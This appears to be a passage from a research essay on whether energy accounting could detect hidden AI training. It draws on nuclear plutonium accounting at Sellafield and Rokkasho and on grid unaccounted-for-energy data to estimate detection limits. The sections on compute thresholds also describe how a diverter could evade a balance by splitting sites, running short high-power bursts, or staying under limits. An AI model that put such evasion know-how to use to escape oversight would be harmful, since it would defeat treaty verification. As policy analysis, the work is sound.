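Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because the plutonium in the tubes and liquid waste is hard to measure and the fuel's original plutonium content is uncertain. If the government's figures are right, just under 1 percent of the total is unexplained. A 1 percent error persisting over the plant's life could easily account for that, but it could also hide seven bombs' worth of plutonium. Tokai handled about 7 tonnes in its lifetime, roughly what Rokkasho would handle in one year.

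Like line losses in an energy balance, the entries for waste and decay are estimates, and any error in them changes the unexplained remainder.

### Sellafield and Thorp

An audit published in February 2005 found a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg, or 3.7 significant quantities, at Sellafield in north-west England. Lyman gives the figure for the whole site, while Kuperman and colleagues attribute it to the fuel plant there. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), insisted that the figure did not mean any plutonium had left its plants. That is plausible, because at a plant as large as Rokkasho with a 1 percent error, 29.6 kg would be well under half a standard deviation, and the MUF would be larger than that in most years, whether positive or negative.

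BNFL also said that Thorp, its large reprocessing plant at Sellafield, had the most advanced systems in the world for estimating the amount of plutonium. In May 2005 the public learned of a leak at Thorp that had gone undiscovered for about nine months. Dissolved fuel containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, 83.4 cubic metres in all, had escaped from a pipe.

The leak is an unusually good test of the accounts because the loss was real, its size is known and nobody was trying to conceal it. The pipe fed one of the two vessels in which staff measured incoming material, so the gap between the shippers' estimates and the plant's measurements should have grown as the pipe leaked. BNFL's safeguards department noticed an abnormal difference in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and staff found the leak a month later. By then 24 significant quantities of plutonium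 were outside the pipes. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, aimed to detect a loss of 8 kg within a month. They had access to the company's accounts and ran their own statistical tests, but there is no sign that they noticed the loss before BNFL did.

The accounts still did better than the plant's safety instruments, several of which were not working. In its review, BNFL praised the safeguards department and explained that the accounts were meant to provide overall balances, not to track material from day to day. Lyman finds this baffling, because BNFL and Euratom officials had told an IAEA symposium in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was fully operational at Thorp. A thief would probably also have tried to falsify some of the measurements, so a theft might have taken longer than eight months to detect.

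### How inspectors responded

Yearly balances are only one part of nuclear inspection. At West Valley, inspectors mostly watched the staff take measurements and copied down the readings. The plant processed fuel in short campaigns, and after each one it had to account to its customer for the plutonium. Karlsruhe ran continuously, so the IAEA kept inspectors on duty or on call around the clock. They copied the paper charts that recorded conditions in 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson report that these records helped resolve discrepancies several times. To hide a diversion, the operator would have had to falsify many charts consistently.

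At Karlsruhe the inspectors also learned that staff were filtering samples before analysing them, which removed particles of undissolved fuel. The measurements therefore missed the plutonium in those particles, and the inspectors thought this was adding to both the shipper-receiver difference and the MUF. Analysing more samples the same way would have repeated the error, so someone had to find out how the laboratory was handling them.

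The IAEA also began to check designs earlier. It used to receive a plant's design information only six months before the plant opened, when any inspection equipment had to fit into a finished building. For Rokkasho, work on the safeguards system began in the early 1990s, during design and construction. The agency now also relies more on seals and cameras. Seals on tanks of plutonium solution can reveal unauthorised withdrawals, and cameras can monitor spent fuel on its way to the machine that chops it up.

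More frequent balances lower the detection limit because less plutonium passes through the plant in each one. About 144 kg of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in an average week. If the only error were 1 percent of this flow, the limit would be 4.7 kg, so inspectors could detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity, as Miller had found for weekly inventories. But a full inventory takes about a week, including the time to clean out the equipment. Near-real-time accounting avoids the shutdown by measuring material while it is still in the process, which introduces other errors. One such system at Rokkasho has a total uncertainty of 6 percent, according to Kuperman and colleagues. A thief who spread the theft of 8 kg over a year would also take only about 150 grams a week, so inspectors need statistical tests that combine many balances.

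Johnson and the critics largely agree about the size of the accounting error. She would respond to an uncertainty of 80 kg by adding other measures, many of which inspectors could carry out during random, short-notice visits. Kuperman and colleagues reply that these visits had not begun by 2014 and that seals and cameras cannot cover all the pipes, valves and pumps in a reprocessing plant. They want countries to postpone new reprocessing plants until inspectors can meet the detection goals.

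The critics are right that the extra measures don't change the accounting limit. If a camera records nothing suspicious, it is less likely that material was diverted, but an inspector can't use the footage to work out how many kilograms might still be missing. But a seal works as well on a tank that fills every day as on one that fills every month, so these measures can remain useful when a plant is too large for accounting alone to reliably detect a diversion, provided they cover the routes a diverter could use. The people who designed Rokkasho's safeguards credited their success mainly to open cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. Lyman expects even a sophisticated system to fail without such cooperation.

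### Rokkasho in 2026

Rokkasho's accounts are still untested at full scale because the plant is unfinished. In 2014 the operator planned to start commercial operation in 2016. By January 2023 it expected to complete the plant in mid-2024 and begin separating plutonium a year later, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2023), a group that studies nuclear weapons materials. In July 2026 an official of Japan's energy agency told the governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant is located, that completion might slip again, and the governor asked for a realistic new schedule, according to 埼玉新聞's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026), an article in a Japanese regional newspaper. Completion remained stalled in September, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

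The error of 0.7 to 1 percent is still a forecast, because nobody can draw up a year's balance for 800 tonnes of fuel until the plant runs at capacity. The throughput is also uncertain. Japan's electricity companies expect the plant to separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year, less than Miller or Johnson assumed. At that throughput, a 1 percent error would put the limit at 217 kg, or 27 significant quantities.

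### From plutonium to electricity

The same arithmetic applies to energy, and large residuals have similar causes. Powder in a glovebox is like an underestimated line loss, and an estimated plutonium content is like an unmetered load.

However, plutonium can be measured again later, because it stays where it is until someone moves it. At Tokai, staff could open the gloveboxes years later and measure what was inside. At Thorp, the missing solution was still on the site. Electricity turns into heat almost as soon as it arrives, so an inspector with a suspicious residual from last year cannot measure that year's flow again. Testing the old meters might reveal a calibration error and allow a correction, but only if the error was the same last year. To measure the flow twice, inspectors need two sets of meters running at the same time, which means installing the second set before there is any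 reason for suspicion. Fuel is a partial exception, because an inspector can remeasure what is left in a coal heap or a gas store.

Electricity is in other ways easier to account for than plutonium. A grid's wires hold almost no energy, so an inspector can draw up a balance every hour without shutting down or cleaning out equipment. Only batteries, reservoirs and other stores need an inventory. But frequent balances do not remove errors that all the balances share.

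A hidden computer also needs power for as long as it runs, whereas a thief who has taken 8 kg of plutonium has enough for a first bomb. An inspector who misses a power diversion in January may still find it in June and stop the rest of the computation. Plutonium that has been missing for five months may already be in a finished weapon, which is why the IAEA's goal includes a deadline for detection as well as an amount.

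## How much electricity grid accounts leave unexplained

The detection-limit tables used assumed percentages. Electricity markets provide observed ones, because market operators have to balance their accounts before they can bill anyone. Operators call the residual in these accounts unaccounted-for energy (UFE).

### How a market settles its accounts

A market operator works out how much electricity each retailer's customers used in every settlement interval, which in Australia lasts five minutes. Interval meters record this directly. Older meters show only a running total, so the operator spreads the usage since the last reading over the intervals, using an estimate of when such customers typically use power. If they use it at other times, the unexplained residual is too high in some intervals and too low in others. These errors cancel by the next reading, but the surplus left by a hidden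 load does not.

The operator also models losses, by multiplying each customer's metered use by a loss factor. With a factor of 1.05, a reading of 100 kWh counts as 105 kWh. According to the Australian Energy Market Operator's page *Loss factors and regional boundaries*, losses come to about 10 percent of the electricity transported between power stations and customers, and the loss factors stay fixed for a year. Since losses grow faster than the current, a fixed factor is too low on a day of heavy demand and too high on a quiet one. If local networks lose 5 percent of the energy they carry and the estimate of that loss is off by a tenth, the residual is wrong by 0.5 percent of the energy carried, even if every meter is perfect.

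AEMO's *UFE Focus Group Meeting 1* gives the formula for a local area, which is the territory of one distribution network:

**UFE = energy from the transmission grid − net flow to neighbouring areas − metered use adjusted for losses.**

Electricity generated inside the area counts as negative use. The formula leaves out the transmission grid, so the Australian figures contain no error from transmission losses. A balance from power station to customer would also include that error.

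Once the operator knows the unaccounted-for energy (UFE), it charges it to the retailers in proportion to the energy their customers used. After that, the accounts always balance, and the cost of any hidden load is spread across other customers' bills. An inspector looking for a hidden load therefore needs the figures from before the UFE was charged.

### Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid. Its *UFE Analysis Reports* define unaccounted-for energy (UFE) as the total generation supplied to the system minus the total load and losses. The yearly reports go back to 2002 and give UFE in megawatt-hours, its cost and its percentage of load, along with any factors that may have contributed to it.

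Customers in the ERCOT system used more than 488 TWh in 2025 (ERCOT, 2026), or 56 GW on average. Every 0.1 percent of that energy left unaccounted for is therefore equivalent to 56 MW, enough for a medium-sized data centre. Consumption rose by about 5.7 percent that year, which added 3 GW to the average load. If the relative error of ERCOT's accounts were a constant 0.2 percent, the detection limit would have risen over the year from about 350 to 370 MW.

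### One week in seven Australian networks

AEMO's *UFE Focus Group Meeting* (2022), a presentation to the industry, gives daily accounts for one week in seven local areas. The presentation does not label its units, but only kilowatt-hours fit the size of these networks. On the Monday, the Jemena network in Melbourne received 11,836.8 MWh from the transmission grid and passed 532.0 MWh on to neighbouring networks. Its adjusted metered use was 11,235.4 MWh. That leaves 69.4 MWh unexplained, an average of 2.9 MW.

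Australia had only recently begun to calculate UFE this way, and data were missing from 21 meters on the boundaries between areas. The presentation therefore gives results before and after a correction for the missing flows. The table converts the weekly totals to average power and to percentages of the load that shares the UFE. The last column gives the standard deviation of the seven daily percentages after the correction.

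| Local area | Average load | UFE before correction | UFE after correction | After correction, in MW | Day-to-day variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jemena | 468 MW | +0.4% | +0.7% | +3.3 | 0.16% |
| CitiPower | 598 MW | −1.6% | +0.3% | +1.5 | 0.28% |
| AusNet | 812 MW | +0.3% | +0.4% | +3.1 | 0.43% |
| United Energy | 833 MW | −0.3% | +0.2% | +2.1 | 0.12% |
| Powercor | 1,229 MW | +1.1% | +0.2% | +2.4 | 0.36% |
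| Essential Energy | 1,282 MW | −1.4% | −0.5% | −6.3 | 0.33% |
| Ergon | 1,620 MW | +2.0% | +1.3% | +20.6 | 0.21% |
| All seven together | 6,843 MW | +0.3% | +0.4% | +26.6 | 0.21% |

Missing data on flows across area boundaries caused much of the original UFE. An average of 11 MW had flowed unrecorded between Ergon, which serves rural Queensland, and Essential Energy, which serves rural New South Wales. Correcting this lowered one area's residual and raised the other's by the same amount. A similar flow between Powercor and CitiPower had made Powercor appear to have a hidden load of 13 MW. These errors cancel in the total for all seven areas.

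The corrected UFE is positive in six areas and negative in one, but the sign can change. In week 19 of 2022, the UFE of the whole Australian market was negative. AEMO warns against using the results from the first reporting period as a benchmark, because complete data became available only in late April 2022. These percentages come from the early days of a new system, and the accounts may have improved since.

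AEMO now publishes new data every four weeks. The files listed for 21 August 2026 in AEMO's *Unaccounted for Energy (UFE) Information and Reports* contain final accounts for weeks 25 to 28 of that year, but revised accounts only for the last four weeks of 2025. An inspector who wants the most accurate residual therefore has to wait about eight months.

### What causes the residual

AEMO's *Calculation and Allocation of Unaccounted for Energy (UFE)* (2022) lists energy theft, inaccurate or faulty meters and estimation errors among the possible causes of UFE. Power that a data centre drew by bypassing its meter would count as theft, so UFE includes the kind of diversion an inspector is looking for.

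Data errors can look like a diversion. In the preliminary accounts for week 19, the UFE of two local areas jumped halfway through the week, as it would if someone had switched on a large hidden load. Both jumps disappeared in the final accounts. AEMO traced one to a wrongly configured connection between Ergon and its neighbour, and better meter data removed the other.

Faulty meters at large sites are harder to rule out. Testing a high-voltage meter can require shutting off the customer's power, and many customers refuse. The owner of a large data centre would have strong commercial reasons to do the same. AEMO's *Strengthening Metering Compliance and Improving UFE Allocation Fairness* (2025) reports that a growing number of high-voltage meters have never had a test or inspection that meets the national rules. A factory drawing 100 MW through a meter that reads 2 percent low would add 2 MW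 to the UFE, about as much as the entire corrected residual of United Energy or Powercor.

Retailers have little reason to insist on a meter test. If the factory's retailer serves a fifth of the area's load, it pays for only a fifth of the missing 2 MW, and its competitors pay for the rest. AEMO proposed charging retailers more for customers with untested meters, for example by counting those customers' energy ten times when sharing out a positive UFE. From September 2027, the new rule in the Australian Energy Market Commission's *Supporting compliance with meter maintenance obligations* (2026) will instead require retailers and large customers to help arrange access and power cuts for meter tests.

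The problem extends to smaller customers. In April 2023, about 300,000 meters, belonging to 4.4 percent of the market's customers, were exempt from the deadlines for repairing faults. An earlier consultation paper, AEMC's *Supporting compliance with meter maintenance obligations* (2025), notes that older meters are exempt from testing and inspection until 2030.

AEMO considered relaxing the testing rules and decided against it. Relaxing them would require evidence that each type of meter stays accurate between tests, and AEMO writes that consistent test results to show this do not yet exist. The same results would also show how much error meters of one type share. Without them, an inspector can only infer the shared error from the UFE itself.

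### A steady residual and a fluctuating one

The detection limit depends more on the UFE's variability than on its size. Jemena's corrected UFE averages 0.7 percent of load, almost twice AusNet's, but it stays between 0.6 and 1.0 percent all week, while AusNet's ranges from −0.1 percent on Sunday to 1.1 percent on Friday. If the inspector knows the normal level and can explain it, a single day's balance has a detection limit of about 2 MW in Jemena's area and 12 MW in AusNet's. Because the variability is estimated from only seven days, either limit could be wrong by a factor of two.

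An inspector can subtract a steady residual only after tracing it to something innocent, such as an underestimated loss factor. A hidden data centre also produces a steady residual, because it runs day and night. If it was already running when the inspector worked out the normal level, its consumption is part of that level, and no later balance will look unusual. Jemena's 3.3 MW could in principle be a hidden load.

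The daily figures are also weak evidence of errors shared between areas. The total of the seven areas' residuals would have a standard deviation of about 8 MW if they fluctuated independently, and 19 MW if they all rose and fell together. The actual figure is 14 MW, because the UFE of most areas was higher from Wednesday to Friday than at the start of the week. Something such as the weather or a common way of estimating losses may have affected several networks at once, but one week of data is too little to identify the cause or rule out coincidence.

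### Does the residual grow with load?

The largest network, Ergon, has the most unaccounted-for energy (UFE), but otherwise the link between size and UFE is weak. Powercor carries more than twice as much power as CitiPower but has only 1.5 times as much UFE. Jemena is the smallest of the seven networks and has the second-highest UFE percentage.

One way to test the relationship is to fit a curve in which the UFE, ignoring its sign, grows as a power of the load. An exponent of 1 means the UFE grows in proportion to load, 0.5 means it grows with the square root of load, and 0 means it doesn't grow. The best fit to the seven networks has an exponent of 1.3, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 3.0, so the data are compatible with all three of those exponents. Leaving out Ergon changes the best fit to 0.5.

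Adding more networks would narrow the interval but would not make the comparison much fairer. Ergon and Essential Energy serve vast rural areas with long lines, where losses are high and hard to model, while CitiPower serves the centre of Melbourne. These differences may matter more than load. Comparing one network over time would avoid them, but its meters and accounting methods also change. A falling percentage of UFE could mean that errors average out as the grid grows, or only that the operator found its missing boundary meters.

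The Australian accounts therefore neither confirm nor contradict the claim that the residual grows in proportion to load. That claim still rests on the arithmetic of shared errors. The accounts do show that networks of around a gigawatt still leave several megawatts unexplained, even with legal accuracy standards and money at stake.

### How much electricity data centres use

Meters don't record what electricity is used for, so estimates of consumption for a particular purpose can be far less certain than the total. Published estimates of how much electricity the world's data centres used in 2020 range from 196 to 1,200 TWh. The gap equals an average of about 115 GW, or 3 percent of today's world electricity generation.

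The top estimates were almost certainly too high, since consumption had reached only about 415 TWh by 2024. But the range shows how poorly analysts knew the industry's consumption, even though the industry was mostly not trying to hide it.

The balance avoids this uncertainty if every declared data centre has a meter and the inspector has access to the readings. If the inspector adds up published estimates for each industry instead, the uncertainty enters the residual. An error of 115 GW in one estimate would be about twice the detection limit for world electricity, which is 59 GW at a relative error of 0.5 percent. The uncertainty also weakens a simpler check, in which the inspector compares a country's total data-centre consumption with what its known computing should need.

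### The observed range of relative error

The Australian figures support relative errors from about 0.1 to 1.3 percent. The lower figure is the day-to-day variation in the steadiest network's residual, and it applies only if the inspector can explain the residual's normal level. If nobody can explain the residual, the relevant figure is the average UFE, which was 1.3 percent for Ergon, or 2 percent when data were missing at the boundaries. For the seven networks together, the day-to-day variation was 0.2 percent of load and the average UFE was 0.4 percent.

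If those combined percentages held for world electricity, the detection limit would be 24 GW with an error of 0.2 percent and 48 GW with 0.4 percent. Over the full range, it would be 12 to about 155 GW. This is a large extrapolation, from 7 GW of Australian load to 3.6 TW. Independent errors would shrink as a percentage of the larger total, but many countries have fewer working meters and more theft than Australia, so the world figure could easily be higher.

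## How much computation a hidden gigawatt supports, and when the amount matters

A hidden load of 12 to 155 GW matters to an AI agreement because of the computation it supports. The danger of that computation may also depend on how much computing everyone else has.

### From watts to operations

The number of operations a hidden site can perform is

**FLOP = power × operations per joule at peak × share of peak achieved × time.**

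A watt is one joule per second. Chips never sustain their peak rate for a whole training run, because they spend some time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, add 575 watts per chip for the rest of the server and about 10 percent more for storage, network switches and other machines. That makes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and they estimate that a cluster of 100,000 draws about 150 MW. A gigawatt therefore runs about 700,000 H100s, at a peak of 7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule.

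AI companies achieve up to 40 percent of the peak in large training runs, according to Patel and Nishball. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the hidden gigawatt performs

10⁹ W × 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

With 8-bit numbers, peak throughput doubles and the share of it achieved drops to 35 percent, which gives 4.2 × 10²⁷ operations. A treaty that limits FLOP would have to specify how to count operations of different precision.

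This calculation assumes that the whole gigawatt powers computing equipment, but an energy balance also includes the power used for cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that a data centre typically draws 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. If the gigawatt also has to power the cooling, it supports about 540,000 H100s, enough for 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

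Newer chips do more computation with the same power. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 MW of computing equipment with the peak performance of 1.475 million H100s. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has the equivalent of 1.019 million H100s on 824 MW. Both sites have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of equipment, or 900,000 when cooling is included. In 100 days, a hidden gigawatt of this hardware could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The amount also depends on the choice of chip. The site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, gets about a third less performance per watt.

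The total amount of computation depends on energy, so a diverter can draw more power for a shorter time and get the same result. A site that draws 1 GW for 100 days uses as much energy as one that draws 274 MW for a year. If a yearly balance has a detection limit of 12 GW, a diverter could draw nearly 44 GW for 100 days, then switch everything off, and stay below the limit.

The gigawatt could also be spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run that uses 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. They argue that a state that wanted to break an agreement could afford this even if it cost 30 percent more. Slow connections between the sites would lower the share of peak performance the chips achieve, and the total FLOP would fall in proportion.

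### Known training runs and legal thresholds

A hidden gigawatt of current chips could do six times as much computation in 100 days as the largest known training run, which produced xAI's model Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that this run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies publish too little about many of their models for outsiders to estimate the computation used to train them, so larger runs may already have taken place.

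Legal thresholds are mostly lower. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It gives developers of such models extra duties but doesn't ban the models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and their enforcement. Of the four proposals that set thresholds, Scher and colleagues' has the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Another would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other two would ban it above 10²⁷.

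The next table shows how long a hidden gigawatt of current chips would take to reach each amount of computation, and how much power would be needed to reach it in 100 days. The figures include power for cooling. The amount for GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, comes from Patel and Nishball.

| Computation | Example | Time with 1 GW | Power for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Lowest proposed ban | 46 minutes | 0.3 MW |
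| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act, one proposed ban | 8 hours | 3 MW |
| 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 | 17 hours | 7 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 | 16 days | 160 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Two proposed bans | 32 days | 320 MW |

Violating the lowest ban takes less power than the hidden load in the example town. Scher and colleagues list two existing models slightly above their limit, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Someone could repeat either training run in 100 days with less than 2 MW. A load of that size would be barely detectable even on the steadiest Australian network.

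An energy balance has a better chance of enforcing the highest thresholds. For Texas, a relative error of 0.2 percent gives a detection limit of 370 MW, enough power for 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which is slightly more than the two highest bans allow. A balance of the whole world's electricity is far too coarse. Even with a relative error of 0.1 percent, its detection limit is 12 GW, enough power for 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or about 75 runs the size of Grok 4's.

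Two of the proposals also cap how fast a group of chips can compute, one at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and the other at 10²⁰. A site using current chips would reach those speeds at about 11 and 110 MW. A speed cap suits power monitoring better than a cap on total FLOP, because a violator can't evade it by running a small site for a long time.

### Efficiency grows faster than energy use

If the detection limit is a fixed fraction f of throughput P, and chips perform η operations per joule, the computation that a diverter can hide each second is proportional to

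**f × P × η.**

Growth in P and growth in η multiply each other. Electricity use grows by about 3 percent a year, and chip efficiency grows much faster, though estimates differ. Scher and Thiergart use about 60 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a slower rate for the best chips, equivalent to doubling every two years, and its *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40 percent. Whole data centres seem to improve more slowly still, perhaps because they also contain older chips and other equipment. Performance per watt rose about 1.7-fold, or 25 to 30 percent a year, between Patel and Nishball's 2024 cluster and the largest sites of 2026.

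The next table shows how much hidden computation would grow in ten years at each rate if throughput grew by 3 percent a year. The growth comes from two factors that multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms to give each one's share.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth from efficiency | Growth from throughput | Growth in hidden computation | Share due to throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
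| 1.6-fold | 110-fold | 1.34-fold | 148-fold | 6% |
| 1.4-fold | 29-fold | 1.34-fold | 39-fold | 8% |
| 1.25-fold | 9-fold | 1.34-fold | 13-fold | 12% |

Rising electricity use therefore explains little of the growth in hidden computation expected over the next decade. At the fastest rate, the computation that fits under the detection limit would grow 110-fold even if an inspector held the limit at 12 GW, compared with 148-fold if the limit rose with electricity use. To keep hidden computation constant, the inspector would have to lower the limit by more than a third every year.

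### When efficiency stops growing

Physics limits how far this can go. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient the present type of chip can become. (CMOS is the circuit technology in nearly all of today's processors.) They add up the two main uses of energy in an operation:

**energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V².**

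The first term is the energy for switching transistors, where Q is the heat from one switch and N is the number of switches per operation. The second is the energy for charging the wires between them, where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. N appears in both terms because Ho and colleagues assume at least one wire per switch. They leave out the current that leaks through idle transistors because they expect it to be negligible in an optimised chip.

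Nobody knows the best achievable value of any of these quantities, so Ho and colleagues drew random values from wide ranges. For example, N ranged from 30 to 3,000 for an operation on 4-bit numbers, and the voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit for 16-bit numbers is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

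Chips would reach that limit in about 2034 if efficiency grew 1.6-fold a year from the H100's level in 2023, and in about 2039 if it grew 1.4-fold a year. The estimate of the limit has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction, so the date could plausibly fall between 2031 and 2044. Progress would probably slow down before the limit instead of stopping abruptly there.

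A technology other than CMOS might be more efficient still. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a 4-bit operation needed only 30 switches, the lowest value that Ho and colleagues consider, and each switch erased one bit at Landauer's minimum, the operation would take about 2,500 times less energy than at their CMOS limit. If efficiency improved 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year, it would reach this level between about 2051 and 2062. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use even less energy, but Ho and colleagues exclude it because it would require a fundamental redesign of the hardware.

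Once efficiency stops improving, the computation that can be hidden at a fixed percentage of energy throughput grows only as fast as throughput does. If throughput grows 3 percent a year, hidden computation would double every 23 years, and would take about 180 years to grow as much as it did from the 207-fold gain in efficiency. In the hypothetical economy of 10,000 TW, throughput would have grown 500-fold. Combined with the efficiency gain, this would let a diverter hide about 100,000 times as much computation as with H100s today.

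By then, many of today's thresholds would be far too small to enforce with any energy balance. A 100-day run the size of Grok 4's needs about 270 MW with H100s, but would need 1.3 MW at the CMOS limit. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP of the same length would need 2.6 kW, about as much as an electric kettle.

### If a fixed amount of computation is dangerous

The absolute number of watts diverted matters most if some fixed amount of computation is enough to cause a disaster, as 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb however much plutonium the world produces. For example, a hidden project might train an AI system that could design a dangerous pathogen or escape human control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training computation would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they set their limit low.

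On this view, growth in the detection limit matters until the limit exceeds what the dangerous project needs. If the project needs 10²⁷ FLOP, a world electricity balance is already too coarse to detect it, and a further rise in the limit would only let the diverter finish sooner or run several such projects. For projects that need more computation, which the balance can still detect, a higher limit could let them go undetected.

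Suppose the dangerous amount is 10²⁹ FLOP, and the inspector calculates a balance over 100 days with a relative error of 0.1 percent. With current chips, the project needs 32 GW, well above the limit of 12 GW. If only electricity use grew, by 2.8 percent a year, the limit would take about 36 years to reach 32 GW. If chips also became 1.6 times more efficient each year, the power the project needs would fall below the limit in two years.

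Better algorithms would speed this up by reducing the computation needed for a given capability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient every year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a slower rate of about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay the same. The 10²⁹ FLOP project would become undetectable after about a year at Gundlach's rate, and after seven or eight months at the faster rate.

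A diverter benefits only from algorithms it knows about, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms as well as large training runs. If the restriction worked, the dangerous amount of computation would fall more slowly, but more efficient chips would still reduce the power it requires. The treaty would also allow its thresholds to be changed after it takes effect. Lowering a threshold keeps it in line with the amount of computation that is dangerous, but makes violations even harder to detect from their energy use.

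### If relative strength decides the outcome

The absolute amount matters less if a hidden AI project is dangerous only when it outperforms everyone else's. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect", in which those with the most computing power still have the most capable AI systems, provided everyone has access to the same improvements. If a diverter can always hide one-fifth as much computation as others openly use, growth gives it no advantage over them.

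The share of data-centre power that a diverter could hide is currently shrinking. The limit of 12 GW for world electricity is a little over a fifth of the 55 GW that all data centres drew in 2025. If data centres draw 108 GW in 2030, as the IEA once projected, and electricity use grows by 3.5 percent a year, the limit will rise to 14 GW but fall to 13 percent of data-centre use. The share of computing power that could be hidden is also shrinking. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the computation that fits under a fixed-percentage limit grows at most about 1.65-fold a year.

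This comparison assumes that the other parties keep training larger models. If a treaty bans them from doing so, a diverter only has to exceed a fixed limit. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, a hidden gigawatt could perform a run 3,100 times larger than any legal one in 100 days. The other parties might then have weaker models despite having far more chips in total. Their advantage in total computing power is therefore least reassuring under the agreements that would rely most on an energy balance.

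### How a contest changes as both sides grow

Even without a ban, a constant ratio doesn't guarantee a constant outcome. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show that when an attacker and a defender both invest more, the outcome often depends on the amounts invested as well as their ratio. Some military theorists had assumed that only the ratio mattered, so that if $3 million of attacking forces could defeat $1 million of defending forces, $6 million could defeat $2 million.

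They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. Economists call this a contest success function. To isolate the effect of growth, Garfinkel and Dafoe keep the ratio R = D/A fixed and calculate

**success from a ratio = F(D/R, D).**

Growth favours the attacker if this quantity rises with D, and the defender if it falls. The paper also uses a reverse measure, the ratio-for-success, defined as the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves a chosen degree of success.

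One of their models is of a ground invasion along a front with ten possible points of attack. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and at most one unit of troops fits at each point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. With one unit on each side, the attacker sends everything to a point where the defender has a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units break through. With two units on each side, 1.2 break through. With five, the defender has half a unit at every point, so the attacker can't break through anywhere.

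Their model of cyberattacks is closer to what a hidden AI project might do. A piece of software has N vulnerabilities, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and repairs D, both at random. The attacker can use those that the defender missed:

**usable vulnerabilities = A × (1 − D/N).**

Suppose there are 1,000 vulnerabilities and the hidden project finds one-fifth as many as the defenders do. The table shows what happens as both sides' computing power grows.

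| Found by defenders | Found by hidden project | Usable by hidden project |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 38 |
| 500 | 100 | 50 |
| 900 | 180 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0 |

Growth in investment first helps the attacker and then the defender, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. It occurs if four conditions hold. First, a defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there. Second, the defender can cover every point with enough investment. Third, at lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps. Fourth, the attack achieves something only if it succeeds somewhere, and even one point is enough.

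Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

**Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).**

With two interceptors for every missile and a P of one half, a quarter of the missiles get through on average, whether that means 2.5 out of 10 or 250 out of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could solve this by launching a very large number of interceptors at once, since they would get in each other's way.

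Garfinkel and Dafoe's models show when a constant hidden share of computation is safe, although they don't discuss hidden computation themselves. If the diverter wants to break into computer systems, growth in computing should eventually favour the defenders, provided they use enough of their computing power to find vulnerabilities and repair them faster than new ones appear. If the hidden project can launch many independent attacks, each with some chance of getting past the defences, the expected damage grows with the absolute amount of hidden computation, even if the hidden share stays constant. Biological attacks might work this way, although Garfinkel and Dafoe leave them for future research.

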